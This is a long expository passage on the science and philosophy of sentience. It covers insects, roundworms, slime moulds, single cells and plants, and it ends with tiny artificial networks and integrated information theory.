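Merker starts with the problem that any moving animal has to tell its own movement from movement around it. When someone turns their head to the left, the image of the room slides across their eyes just as it would if the room had turned to the right. The brain could work out which happened separately for each sense, but for an active animal it is more efficient to combine the senses in one model of the body and its surroundings, and correct that model for the body's own movement. In mammals, much of this happens in the superior colliculus, a layered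 structure in the roof of the midbrain. Fish have the same structure, called the optic tectum.

Neighbouring regions add information about what the animal needs and what it has learned. Possible actions then compete for control of the body. Merker proposes that this single model, weighted by the animal's needs, gives the animal a point of view, and that experience comes with that point of view.

Klein and Barron argue that insect brains do the same jobs with different anatomy:

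| Job | Vertebrate structures | Insect structures |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body among other things | Superior colliculus or optic tectum | Central complex |
| Using past experience | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Tracking needs such as hunger | Hypothalamus and connected areas | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Choosing between actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum |

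The central complex in the insect brain combines information from the eyes with information about the body's position, and helps the insect hold a course. In fruit flies, researchers have found signals there that take account of the fly's own movement.

Merker himself had excluded insects in 2007 because he thought that an insect's brain gathers information while local clusters of neurons along the body control its actions. Klein and Barron call this view outdated. They point out that small, chemically specific lesions near the central complex can abolish an insect's voluntary behaviour. A jewel wasp exploits this when it stings a cockroach in the brain. The cockroach can still walk but rarely starts walking on its own, and the wasp leads it away by an antenna.

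### Is the midbrain enough?

The insect argument works only if the midbrain is enough for experience in vertebrates and whatever performs the same function in an insect is enough too. Birch describes it as a kind of argument from analogy, but one backed by a specific theory, so any problem with the theory is also a problem for the argument.

Klein and Barron support the first claim with evidence from anaesthesia and coma. Many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and people regain consciousness as structures there become active again. But this evidence is also consistent with those structures only enabling consciousness, while other parts of the brain produce it. Showing that the midbrain is sufficient requires cases in which it works without a cortex, and the best human examples are children born without most of theirs. Some of these children smile, cry and respond to familiar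 people, but they cannot report what they feel, and many have some cortex left.

The philosopher Sean Hermanson thinks that Klein and Barron overestimate this evidence. Key and two colleagues object in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* that the case for insect pain depends on assumptions about the midbrain that hardly anyone has examined. Even Mallatt and Feinberg, who mostly support the insect argument, consider parts of Merker's theory controversial and suggest modifying them. Klein and Barron acknowledge that many researchers reject the theory altogether.

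The second claim depends on how closely two brains must match for both to support experience. If they only need to combine the same kinds of information for the same purpose, the central complex is a good match for the superior colliculus. But if experience depends on some detail of how vertebrate neurons do this, the central complex might lack it. Nobody knows which details matter, so the claim is hard to confirm or refute.

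Experience is also distinct from sentience. Klein and Barron separate the capacity for experience from its contents, which they expect to vary considerably between animal groups. An insect could have a point of view on its surroundings without finding anything painful. Merker's model includes the animal's needs, so hunger or injury would presumably affect how things appeared to the insect, but that does not show that an injury hurts.

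### Adamo's doubts about insects

One of two objections the biologist Shelley Adamo makes in *Subjective experience in insects* (2016) is that Klein and Barron's definition of experience is so broad that some robots might meet it. A robot that maps a building also has to correct for its own movement, and may head for a charger when its battery runs low. Klein and Barron say that, as far as they know, no existing machine has the right kind of centralised modelling, but they would need to explain what such a robot lacks.

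Adamo has raised the same difficulty for fish, because engineers can build robots that learn and show pain behaviour without any inner experience. She suggests studying the neural networks of zebrafish directly with optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons.

Her other objection is that natural selection should be less likely to favour feeling in insects, especially if an unfelt signal would protect them almost as well. Neurons use energy, and an extra one increases a small brain's energy use by a larger proportion. If feeling took 10,000 extra neurons (a figure chosen only for illustration), they would add about 7% to the number in a fruit fly's brain and 1% to the number in a honeybee's, but only one neuron for every 8.6 million that a person already has.

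Adamo's argument works only if feeling needs circuits beyond those that control behaviour. Klein and Barron argue that it doesn't, because an insect already needs a unified model of itself in space to fly between flowers, and experience comes with that model. Adamo's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt insect feeling if one already thinks that feeling needs its own circuits, but a weak one otherwise.

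### Why the worm falls below the line

Klein and Barron don't think every nervous system supports experience. They exclude box jellyfish, whose sense organs steer different parts of the body without a central controller. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a closer case, because it has a centralised nervous system that combines several senses with information about its internal state.

Klein and Barron argue that the worm cannot tell where objects are in relation to one another or to itself, and that it can link two things only when it meets them together. A hungry ant or bee heads for a place where it has found food before, whereas a hungry worm moves more and disperses at random. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm responds to its immediate surroundings with immediate movements and has no point of view.

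*What if worms were sentient?* challenges this with a 2021 experiment in which worms learned to find food in a T-shaped maze. The worms relied on touch and their sense of body position, and still went the right way after the experimenters removed the food cues. The paper argues that if spatial modelling is both necessary and sufficient for experience, Klein and Barron should accept that worms have experience.

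The maze result counts against the claim that all the worm's behaviour is a reaction to what it currently senses, but it is weaker evidence that the worm has a map. A worm that had learned only to bend a certain way at the junction would also reach the correct arm, without representing where anything was. Psychologists have separated these possibilities in rats by starting the animals from the opposite side of the maze. A rat that has learned the place turns the other way to reach it, while one that has learned the turn repeats it and ends up in the wrong arm. A worm that reached the learned place in this test would be a serious problem for Klein and Barron's boundary.

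There is a similar disagreement over whether the worm has an integrative brain region. In the debate over the eight criteria, Irvine and Barrett judged that the worm fails this one, while *What if worms were sentient?* counts it as met, along with four others. The worm has about 180 neurons in and around a ring in its head, where signals from different senses converge on a tightly connected group of interneurons, the cells between sensory and motor neurons. Both sides describe the same wiring diagram but disagree about how much convergence a cluster of neurons needs to count as an integrative region.

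### Looking at how the brain does it

Klein and Barron returned to the problem in 2025 with *Phenomenal interface theory*. They accept that a list of behavioural markers is a reasonable way to judge whether an animal is conscious. But they argue that such a list cannot explain how or why the animal is conscious, and that invertebrate behaviour is difficult to interpret because invertebrates have hard bodies and short lives. They instead ask what problem a brain has to solve and how it solves it.

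*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* summarises Klein and Barron's answer. A mobile animal lives among rewards that come and go. It uses sensory information, the state of its body and its memory of past rewards to work out an expected value for each action it might take, then chooses one and updates its expectations. To compare the actions, it needs a common currency, and Klein and Barron propose that a "phenomenal interface" provides one. In insects, they think, the mushroom bodies update the values while the central complex tracks where things are.

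This resembles Cabanac's theory of pleasure, but Klein and Barron use a more complex mathematical model, in which the values of different goals need not simply add up. For example, suppose one flower patch scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, and another scores 5 for each. Adding the scores gives both patches 10, while multiplying them gives the first 0 and the second 25. An animal that must meet all its needs to survive would do better with something like multiplication.

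Looking at mechanisms in this way gives a principled reason to treat a worm's trade-offs differently from a bee's, whereas someone who only counts trade-offs has to add the distinction afterwards.

However, the theory doesn't explain why a common currency would be felt. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* notes that Klein and Barron set aside scepticism about animal consciousness. Their framework is for people who do the same, and it identifies where in an insect to look. Accumulating evidence hasn't produced proof either. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a 2025 review, lists work on attention, sleep, prediction and several kinds of memory, and says that none of it formally demonstrates consciousness on its own. It recommends testing all of these abilities in a single species.

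### Turning nociception down from above

In people, the brain can damp signals from an injury when they reach the spinal cord, through pathways that run down from the brainstem. This is called descending control, and it is partly why a wounded soldier may feel little pain until the fighting is over. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons, Sajedeh Sarlak and Lars Chittka argued that insects probably have it too, since they respond less to harm in some circumstances and have nerve cells running from the brain to where signals from an injury arrive.

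Two studies of fruit-fly larvae published in 2023 traced the pathways. One, by Oikawa and colleagues, examined the signalling molecule drosulfakinin, which is related to one that helps regulate nociception in mammals. Mutant larvae that lacked the molecule or its receptors were oversensitive to harmful heat. The researchers then identified neurons that carry the molecule down from the brain and inhibit the response.

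Nakamizo-Dojo and colleagues found a different set of neurons, which run from the larva's brain to the endings of its nociceptors. When starved larvae ate glucose, these neurons became active and stayed active. They reduced the signal the nociceptors passed on, and the larvae were less likely to try to escape from harm. A starved larva that has found food is therefore more likely to keep eating through an injury that would otherwise make it flee.

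These results weaken the old argument that insects can't feel pain because they carry on feeding or mating after an injury. If an insect's brain can turn down its response to injury, the lack of a response doesn't show that the insect is incapable of pain, any more than it does for a soldier who doesn't react to a wound.

Descending control is much weaker as evidence for pain. It shows that the brain regulates nociception, but a brain could also regulate a signal that isn't felt. The worm does something comparable with far fewer cells, since hunger makes its nociceptors less sensitive to fructose. It would be more informative to find that an insect's brain changed how bad an injury felt without changing how well the insect detected it, as some drugs do in people, but nobody has a way to measure that in a larva.

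### How many neurons, and how they connect

Some researchers think that insects and worms have too few neurons to feel. Feinberg and Mallatt attributed experience to most vertebrates but were undecided about insects for this reason. A honeybee's brain has just under a million neurons, and a mouse's has about 68 million. Klein and Barron reply that the number matters only if it limits how the brain is organised, and that insects use their neurons very efficiently. The nucleus accumbens, one part of the human reward system, is bigger than a bee's whole brain, yet a few widely branching neurons do a similar job in the bee.

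Animal Ethics' *Invertebrate sentience* notes that the roundworm carries out precise mating manoeuvres and has long-term memory with 302 neurons. The fruit fly is a more relevant comparison because part of its central complex works as a compass. A patch of activity moves around a ring of cells as the fly turns, and the ring has only about 50 main cells. A compass is much less than a full model of the body in its surroundings. But if 50 cells can form the core of a compass, 302 neurons might be enough for at least a crude spatial model, and the worm's lack of one would come from how its neurons connect.

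Another proposal, from the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, concerns those connections. He argues that a visual signal that only travels forward through the brain remains unconscious, and that experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Connections that form such loops are called recurrent, and the worm has many of them. Of the connections that all adult worms share, about 45% run forward from sensory neurons towards the interneurons, about 35% link neurons of the same class, and about 20% run back towards the sensory neurons. Lamme had the visual cortex in mind and may require a particular kind of loop. But if recurrence alone is required, a worm meets the requirement, as do some artificial networks with a handful of units.

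| Proposed requirement | Trout | Honeybee | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | No neocortex; **disputed** whether other parts of the forebrain do the same job | No | No |
| Midbrain-like model of the body in space | Yes, based on the optic tectum | **Disputed**: the central complex does similar work with different anatomy | Probably not; **disputed** because of the maze experiment |
| Minimum number of neurons | Probably millions, judging by the zebrafish's 10 million | Just under 1 million; **disputed** whether this is enough | 302; too few for most people who propose a minimum |
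| Recurrent connections | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice of requirement matters most for the trout, which fails the first and passes the rest. Most of the disagreement about the bee is over whether a similar function is enough when the anatomy is different, and more detailed maps of its brain may not resolve that. An experiment could most easily change the worm's entry in the second row, because researchers already know how to get worms through a maze.

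## Slime moulds, single cells and plants

Proposals about the cortex, the midbrain and the number of neurons concern organisms that have neurons. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has none, but it can weigh food against danger and find the shortest route through a maze. Plants and other single-celled organisms also show some of the behaviour that counts as evidence of feeling in animals. A few biologists conclude that every living thing feels, but most conclude that the behaviour doesn't require feeling. That raises the question of how strongly such behaviour supports the case for feeling in bees and crabs.

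### How a slime mould moves

In *Slime Mould and Philosophy* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Sims describes *Physarum* as a giant yellow cell that lives on dead logs and tree stumps and eats bacteria, yeast and decaying matter. In its feeding stage it is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can cover 900 square centimetres and crawl up to five centimetres an hour. Its front edge spreads out like a fan, and the cell forms a network of tubes behind it.

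Fluid flows back and forth through the tubes every one to five minutes as their walls contract and relax, using the same kind of proteins as human muscle. This pulsing also steers the cell:

1. Where the cell touches food, the walls nearby pulse faster and soften. Where it meets strong light or certain salts, they stiffen.
2. Fluid flows towards the softer parts, and the rest of the cell gradually follows.
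3. Each patch of wall draws its neighbours towards its own rhythm, so food at one end can affect the movement of the other end.
4. Tubes that carry more fluid thicken, and tubes that carry less wither.

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould fill a small maze that had food in two places and four routes between them. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until one tube joined the food by the shortest path. The tubes along that path outlasted the others because they carried the most fluid, so no part of the cell had to compare the routes.

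### Rich food in the light or poor food in the dark

Strong light harms *Physarum*, so experimenters can use it to make a patch of food risky. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch-choice decisions*, offered slime moulds a choice between a richer and a poorer patch. When both patches were in the shade, every slime mould chose the richer one, whether or not it had been starving. When the richer patch was in the light, its food had to be about five times as concentrated as the food in the shade before the slime moulds chose it.

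Choosing in this way meets the criterion for motivational trade-offs, at least in outline. The cell could do it through its pulsing tubes. Food softens the tube walls and light stiffens them, so the cell can flow to wherever the combined effect is most favourable. Wall stiffness then serves as a common currency, the role Cabanac gave to pleasure.

Yong's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes a follow-up in which Latty and Beekman offered slime moulds 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light. The slime moulds chose each about equally often. When the researchers added a third option, 1% oatmeal in the dark, hardly any slime moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% oatmeal and only 20% the 5%. An option that nobody wants shouldn't affect the choice between the other two, yet people, starlings and honeybees make the same mistake. This shared mistake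 need not indicate a shared mental life, because it could affect anything that values options by comparing them with one another, including a cell whose parts adjust to their neighbours.

Latty and Beekman also found in 2011 that when slime moulds face a difficult choice, their faster decisions tend to be worse. In the 2022 study *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making*, slime moulds offered three identical patches of food reached one sooner when all three were richer, even though there was nothing to gain by choosing one over another. Studies of human decisions have found both patterns too, but neither pattern meets any of the eight criteria for pain, because those criteria don't concern how fast an animal decides.

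### The two-armed bandit

A gambler with two slot machines has to try both to find out which pays better, but every turn on the worse machine wastes money. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave slime moulds a version of this problem. They put a small piece of slime mould between two arms, each made of 31 one-millimetre blocks of agar, some plain and some containing oats. In one setup, the first arm had four blocks with oats and the second had eight.

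When the food was evenly spaced, the slime moulds typically explored about seven blocks on each arm and then moved quickly along the better one. When the food was scattered at random, they explored about eleven before committing to an arm. Most chose the better arm, even though the worse one often had more food in its first few blocks. They must therefore have combined information from several blocks.

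Reid and colleagues compared the movements with ten possible rules. The best match was

chance of moving right = *R* ÷ (*R* + *L*)

where *R* and *L* are the numbers of food blocks found so far on the right and left, with one added to each. A slime mould that had found three on the right and one on the left would move right with a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or about 67%. A rule based on following chemical traces of nearby food matched the movements poorly.

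This rule performs well compared with the best possible strategy, which takes much more calculation. Reid and colleagues point out that the cell could follow it without a central tally, by reinforcing whichever parts of itself have found food. Each slime mould faced the problem only once, so it didn't learn the rule from experience. The rule evolved, as did the parasitic wasps' rule for leaving a group of caterpillars.

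### Getting used to quinine

Slime moulds can learn to tolerate a bitter substance. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes the original experiment, which Boisseau and colleagues published in 2016. Once a day, each slime mould had to cross an agar bridge to reach fresh food. Some of the bridges contained quinine, which normally slows *Physarum* down. Over five days, the slime moulds crossed the quinine more and more readily. They still avoided caffeine, and slime moulds that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so they weren't exhausted or less sensitive to everything.

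*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* (2023) found the same effect after four days of training. It is less clear how the cell stores what it has learned. Experiments with salt suggest that the cell absorbs the repellent and that the stored chemical acts as the memory. The effect can spread when two slime moulds fuse, because their contents mix. But in the quinine experiments, the tubes changed from a branching pattern to a mesh during training, and disrupting the network afterwards changed the slime moulds' behaviour. If the shape of the network matters too, a stored chemical can't be the whole explanation. In 2022, another team found the opposite effect with salt, with slime moulds becoming more likely to avoid it after repeated exposure.

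Saigusa and colleagues reported a more surprising kind of memory in 2008. Cold, dry air makes *Physarum* slow down. After three bouts of it at regular intervals, such as an hour apart, slime moulds slowed down when the fourth was due, even though the air hadn't changed. The 2016 article *Intelligence, Cognition, and Language of Green Plants* cites this ability in arguing that single cells, and any network of comparable complexity, are conscious. But *Physarum* has many natural rhythms, and one of them may simply have synchronised with the bouts of cold air, though nobody has tested this explanation.

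None of this amounts to associative learning. Chris Reid, who led the bandit study, says in The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* that *Physarum* has yet to show convincing signs of it. In a 2011 experiment that paired food with low temperatures, slime moulds later moved towards the cold more readily, but they may just have got used to it.

### How a slime mould scores

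The table shows which of the eight criteria these experiments could satisfy if the criteria did not require neurons or a brain.

| Experiment | Criteria it could satisfy |
|---|---|
| Rich food in the light or poor food in the dark | Trade-offs, and arguably receptors for harm, integration, and a link between the two |
| Choosing quickly or accurately | None |
| Two-armed bandit | Arguably integration; it involves no harm |
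| Getting used to quinine | None; habituation is not associative learning |
| Anticipating cold air | At most a weak case for learning |

On this generous reading, *Physarum* meets four criteria. That would count as "substantial" evidence of sentience under the 2021 rule and match the score that bees, wasps and ants received in 2022. But the evidence for all four comes from a single experiment and shows only one ability, because a cell can't weigh food against light without detecting the light and combining its effects with the food's.

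### Can a single cell learn by association?

In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria. The cells later gathered around a clean wire. Critics replied that bacteria from the earlier dips could have stayed in the water and attracted them. According to The Scientist, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman thinks this criticism persisted because people already assumed that single cells couldn't learn. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the dispute.

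Some later experiments had better controls. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* (2023) cites a report that electric shocks can train paramecia to tell light from dark. In another experiment, some paramecia received a signal just before a stimulus that made them react, while others received the same number of signals and stimuli at unrelated times. The first group began to respond in anticipation of the stimulus, and the researchers concluded that the stimuli had not simply made the cells more reactive in general.

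A 2021 study of three species of amoeba may be stronger evidence of learning. Amoebas in an electric field normally move towards the cathode. The researchers put an attractive protein fragment at the anode, and the amoebas went there instead. Many still moved towards the anode when the researchers later applied the field without the fragment. Ken Cheng, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that this was probably the best evidence of learning in single cells because the amoebas went against their natural tendency. It would be good for another laboratory to repeat the study.

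The newest claim concerns *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell about a millimetre long that contracts into a ball when jolted. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes how Gershman and his colleagues gave the cells a weak tap and then a strong one a second later, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, and then the response faded. The increase counts as associative learning only if it depends on the weak tap coming just before the strong one, because strong taps might make a cell jumpier regardless of their timing.

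There is much less doubt that *Stentor* habituates. In one large set of experiments, researchers tapped 1,200 cells 60 times each, left them alone for one to five hours, and then tapped them 60 more times. The cells' responses largely recovered during the break, but the cells habituated faster to the second series. Two leaky buckets in a row could explain this, if each tap adds to a fast bucket that in turn fills a slow one. The 2026 paper *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, so a cell may need only a few interacting genes to habituate.

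UCSF (2026) reports that *Stentor* uses molecular machinery like that in human neurons to learn to ignore taps. However, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein production made the cells habituate faster, the opposite of their effect in animals. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that *Stentor* feels the taps, because neurons in a disconnected spinal cord have this machinery too.

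### Plants under anaesthetic

Plants can benefit from learning which disturbances to ignore. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) points out that a mimosa can't photosynthesise properly with its leaves closed, so it benefits from reopening them in the rain. The evidence that plants learn by association is much weaker. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to grow towards a fan that had previously signalled light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 and did not find the effect. In *Debunking a myth* (2020), Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues add that even a successful result would be little evidence of consciousness, because classical conditioning doesn't require it.

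Mallatt and colleagues also compare the signals that follow an injury. In plants these travel at about a millimetre a second, while even the slow pain-related signals in human nerves travel at half a metre to two metres a second. An injured plant may need ten minutes to several hours before it can produce another such signal. Slowness doesn't rule out feeling, since nobody knows how fast a signal must be. The function of the signals matters more than their speed. According to Mallatt and colleagues, electrical signals in plants directly control things like water balance, rather than combining information as a nervous system does.

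Ether stops a Venus flytrap from snapping shut and a mimosa from folding its leaves, and both recover when the ether wears off. Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The CBC theory and its entailments*, ask why plants would be sensitive to such drugs if they felt no pain, and why wounded plants would produce anaesthetics of their own.

Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, answer the first question by looking at what anaesthetics do. Many act on ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane, and some affect the cell's internal scaffolding. Plants have both. A flytrap needs electrical signals to close, so a drug that disrupts those signals would stop it closing whether or not it felt anything.

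They answer the second question by looking at where plants keep substances such as morphine, cocaine and nicotine. Plants store them in sealed compartments and release them when an animal or an infection breaks the cells open. By then those cells are dead, and barriers protect their neighbours. The chemicals defend the plant against whatever is eating it and would be no use for soothing the plant.

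Robinson and colleagues say in this reply that plants share the main targets of anaesthetics, but also that plants lack the targets that would relieve pain or stress. This is unclear, but they presumably mean that plants have the channels without the nervous system. If so, they are assuming that pain needs a nervous system, which is the point in dispute.

If an anaesthetic stops a plant moving, that doesn't show the plant had any consciousness to lose. A patient under general anaesthetic lies still, but so does a fully conscious patient who has received only a muscle relaxant. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) notes that anaesthetics work even on individual cells. This fits the view that all cells are conscious, but it also fits the view that the drugs disrupt basic machinery that all cells share. A plant could meet the criterion on painkillers and anaesthetics as worded, but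 that would tell us almost nothing about whether it feels.

### The case that every cell feels

Reber, a psychologist, and the plant biologist František Baluška are the best-known defenders of the "cellular basis of consciousness", the view that all living things are sentient and nothing else is. Reber and colleagues give three main reasons. First, they doubt that bacteria's abilities to navigate, remember and cooperate each evolved separately and without feeling. Second, they think it would be nearly miraculous for sentient animals to descend from ancestors that felt nothing, a problem they call the "emergentist's dilemma". Third, they say that nobody has identified what neurons have that other cells lack.

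The first reason depends on how hard the abilities are to explain. A bacterium can find food by comparing a chemical's concentration now with its concentration a moment ago, and Robinson and colleagues say a few molecular reactions account for this. They think bacteria that seem to anticipate events are following links that evolution built in, such as a link between temperature and oxygen levels, which often change together. Mallatt and colleagues describe amoebas and cancer cells that find their way through mazes by breaking down an attractive chemical as they go. This lowers its concentration around them, so they can follow the rising concentration ahead, even around corners.

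Robinson and colleagues go too far when they say that such explanations leave "no place for consciousness". As with the roundworm's decision circuit, knowing how a system works doesn't prove that it feels nothing. But the explanations do undermine the argument that bacteria are sentient because their abilities would be very hard to explain otherwise.

A simpler answer to the emergentist's dilemma is that feeling could have evolved from precursors that were not themselves feeling. Reber and colleagues accept that flight and colour vision evolved, and say that these abilities had precursors in ancient microbes, even though those microbes could not fly or see colour. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) proposes that sensing came first, without needing a nervous system, and that sentience came later. Reber and colleagues admit that they face their own dilemma of explaining how the first sentient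 cell arose from chemicals that felt nothing. Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, look for the answer in structures such as the cell's excitable membrane. Finding structures that let a cell respond to its surroundings would not by itself show that the cell feels anything when it responds.

The question about neurons is their best point. Robinson and colleagues reply that all the standard theories restrict consciousness to organisms with complex brains, but their own summary of integrated information theory says that even simple non-living systems have some. Mallatt and colleagues have better evidence. Damage to the brain can reduce a person's consciousness, while losing cells from elsewhere in the body doesn't. This shows that a person's experience depends on the brain, but not that a liver cell has no experience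 of its own, since the person would never notice if it did. Reber has suggested that the body's cells passed some of their consciousness to the nervous system and kept the rest. Mallatt and colleagues call this probably untestable, which seems right.

Reber and colleagues use "sentience", "consciousness" and "cognition" as loose synonyms, so almost any evidence that a cell processes information counts as evidence that it feels. The broad definition in the DishBrain paper had the same effect. *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* (2023) draws a more modest conclusion from similar evidence: scientists should consider the possibility that cells have a subjective side.

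### Cognition without a claim about feeling

Sims takes a position between these two camps. His main example is the slime trail that *Physarum* leaves behind. The slime mould usually avoids its own trail, which keeps it from searching the same ground twice. In a 2012 experiment, Reid and colleagues put a U-shaped barrier between slime moulds and sugar. The slime moulds were much less efficient at getting around it when the researchers had covered the whole dish in slime, which hid the moulds' own trails.

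Sims asks whether the slime mould's trail is a form of memory and, if so, whether explaining it requires the idea of cognition. In 2022, he and Julian Kiverstein argued that the trail is part of the slime mould's cognition even though it lies outside the cell, much as a notebook might be part of a forgetful person's memory. He presents the conclusions in his book as tentative and open to revision by experiments.

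This approach takes the slime mould's abilities seriously without treating them as experiences. Robinson and colleagues could accept much of it, because they too define cognition broadly, in a way that doesn't require consciousness. Sims's discussion of individuality raises a further difficulty for the view that slime moulds feel. A piece cut from a slime mould begins acting as a separate individual within minutes, and it can later fuse with another. If the original felt something, it is hard to say how many subjects there would be after each cut or fusion. This doesn't prove that slime moulds feel nothing, but explaining how they find food doesn't require an answer.

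### Which belief should change?

Slime moulds can make trade-offs between food and harm. One could conclude either that slime moulds feel or that such trade-offs don't require feeling. Which conclusion a person draws depends mostly on how confident they already were in each.

Someone might start with a 1% chance that slime moulds are sentient and, independently, a 30% chance that trade-offs are impossible without feeling. Out of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, trade-offs need feeling in 300, and in 297 of those the slime mould feels nothing. Latty and Beekman's experiment rules out those 297, because the slime mould made a trade-off. If the result was equally likely in all the others, 703 possibilities remain. The slime mould is sentient in 10 of them (about 1.4%), and trade-offs need feeling in 3 (about 0.4%).

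| Chance that slime moulds are sentient, before | The same chance, after | Chance that trade-offs need feeling, after (30% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 14% | 4% |
| 50% | 59% | 18% |

Someone who doubted that slime moulds are sentient should therefore keep doubting it and almost abandon the idea that trade-offs require feeling. Reber and colleagues were already almost certain that slime moulds are sentient, so the experiment gives them little reason to change their minds about either claim. But they can't expect it to persuade anyone who was less sure to begin with.

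The trade-offs made by *Physarum* show that a trade-off does not require feeling, but the evidence from bees still has some weight. Animals with brains might use feelings to make trade-offs, just as birds use wings to fly although balloons need none. The bees at the heated feeders also relied on learned associations, and *Physarum* has not convincingly shown that kind of learning. If the results from amoebas and *Stentor* hold up, however, simple associative learning will also be hard to defend as a sign of feeling, because single cells would be capable of it too.

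A slime mould moves towards oats and away from light because its tubes soften and stiffen. This mechanism would not obviously explain why a slime mould learned to seek out an anaesthetic only when it was injured, so finding one that did would be more interesting.

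## Artificial systems with few components

Small artificial networks are a useful check on theories of consciousness because their builders can inspect every part, and because some theories seem to imply that two connected neurons are conscious. These networks can be far simpler than even a slime mould, which is a living cell whose chemistry biologists only partly understand.

### The small network argument

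*Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) takes several features that researchers had proposed as the basis of consciousness and, for each one, describes a tiny network that has it.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A tiny network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent connections | Two neurons that send signals to each other |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons that fire together |
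| A winner-take-all competition that settles into a stable state | Seven neurons: three that compete, three that supply their input, and one that adjusts the process |
| High complexity | Nine neurons in three loosely connected clusters |
| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, which needs only one neuron to sense the temperature and one to switch the heater |

The nine-neuron network is designed to score high on a measure proposed by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman. The measure is high when a cluster of neurons interacts strongly within itself, interacts weakly with everything else, and has many possible states. The connections between the network's clusters are weak, which meets the second condition. To get many states, Herzog and colleagues imagine that each neuron's state is a string of binary digits, and that the three neurons in a cluster agree on one digit at a time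 by majority vote. The first digit takes 100 milliseconds, the next 50, then 25, and so on, so the total never reaches 200 milliseconds, however many digits there are. Ten digits already give 1,024 possible states. This is slightly unfair to the theory, since a neuron that can do all this is more like a small computer.

Someone who thinks one of these features is sufficient for consciousness can accept that the network with that feature is conscious, add a requirement that the network doesn't meet, or concede that the theory is incomplete. Herzog and colleagues don't doubt that recurrence and complexity matter, but they think the theories are incomplete.

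### Adding a requirement

Herzog and colleagues argue that it does not help to add the obvious further requirements for consciousness: attention, cognition and size. A few extra neurons can supply the additional input that some models use for attention. As for cognition, a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2, presumably without being conscious. To test size, they imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours. There is no obvious reason to think this line is more conscious than a line of three.

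The long line shows that size isn't enough, but a theory could require both many neurons and rich connections between them. Its defenders would then have to say how many neurons are needed and justify that number.

Another possible reply is that the tiny networks don't really do what the theories describe. In global workspace theory, as Birch explains it, broadcasting a signal is not enough. Sensory, motor, evaluative and memory systems must compete for access to the workspace, which sends the winning information back to all of them. A few neurons around a hub can't do that. However, a group of researchers that included Birch found "no obvious technical barriers" to building a minimal workspace in software. The smallest system that meets the full requirement would be larger than the tiny networks, but it could still be very simple compared with a brain. Birch allows that this may be a sign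 that the theories are immature, rather than a reason to think that simple software is conscious.

In Hakwan Lau's theory, a perception becomes conscious when a monitoring process classifies it as a reliable picture of the world, rather than as imagination or noise. Lau accepts that very simple programs and robots may therefore be conscious, although he also expects the classification to guide a rational agent's plans. Birch points out that to be sentient, such a program would also need to represent things as good or bad and monitor those evaluations in the same way.

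### Integrated information in two neurons

Victor Lamme, who links experience to recurrent signals, has accepted that small recurrent networks have an extremely small amount of consciousness. Integrated information theory, which is more mathematical, leads to a similar view. Tononi and Koch (2015) write that consciousness comes in degrees and can occur in some very simple systems, but never in a feedforward network, however complex, where signals travel in only one direction.

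Integrated information theory's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly the information that a system's parts carry together beyond what they carry separately. Suppose two neurons can each be on or off, and each copies the other's previous state at every step. If all four combinations are equally likely, the pair's current state predicts its next state completely, which provides 2 bits of information. Each neuron's current state doesn't help predict its own next state, so the separate parts provide 0 bits. Φ is therefore 2 − 0 = 2 bits, at least in the early version of the measure used in *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011).

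In later versions of integrated information theory, a feedforward network has no integrated information because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. The thermostat's two neurons therefore have none, while the two neurons that copy each other have some.

Finding Φ exactly means comparing every way of dividing the system into parts. There are 5 ways to divide three elements and 115,975 ways to divide ten. Edlund and colleagues put the number for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* at about 4.8 × 10<sup>457</sup>. So although biologists have the worm's complete wiring diagram, nobody can calculate its Φ by checking every division.

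If tiny networks are conscious, it is unclear how to count conscious systems. Herzog and colleagues ask what happens when someone connects two conscious networks of three neurons each. The result might be one conscious system, two, or several that overlap. A human brain would contain an enormous number of small conscious networks, yet a person seems to have a single stream of experience. Integrated information theory addresses this by holding that only the set of elements with the highest Φ is conscious, and that any smaller or larger set that overlaps with it is not.

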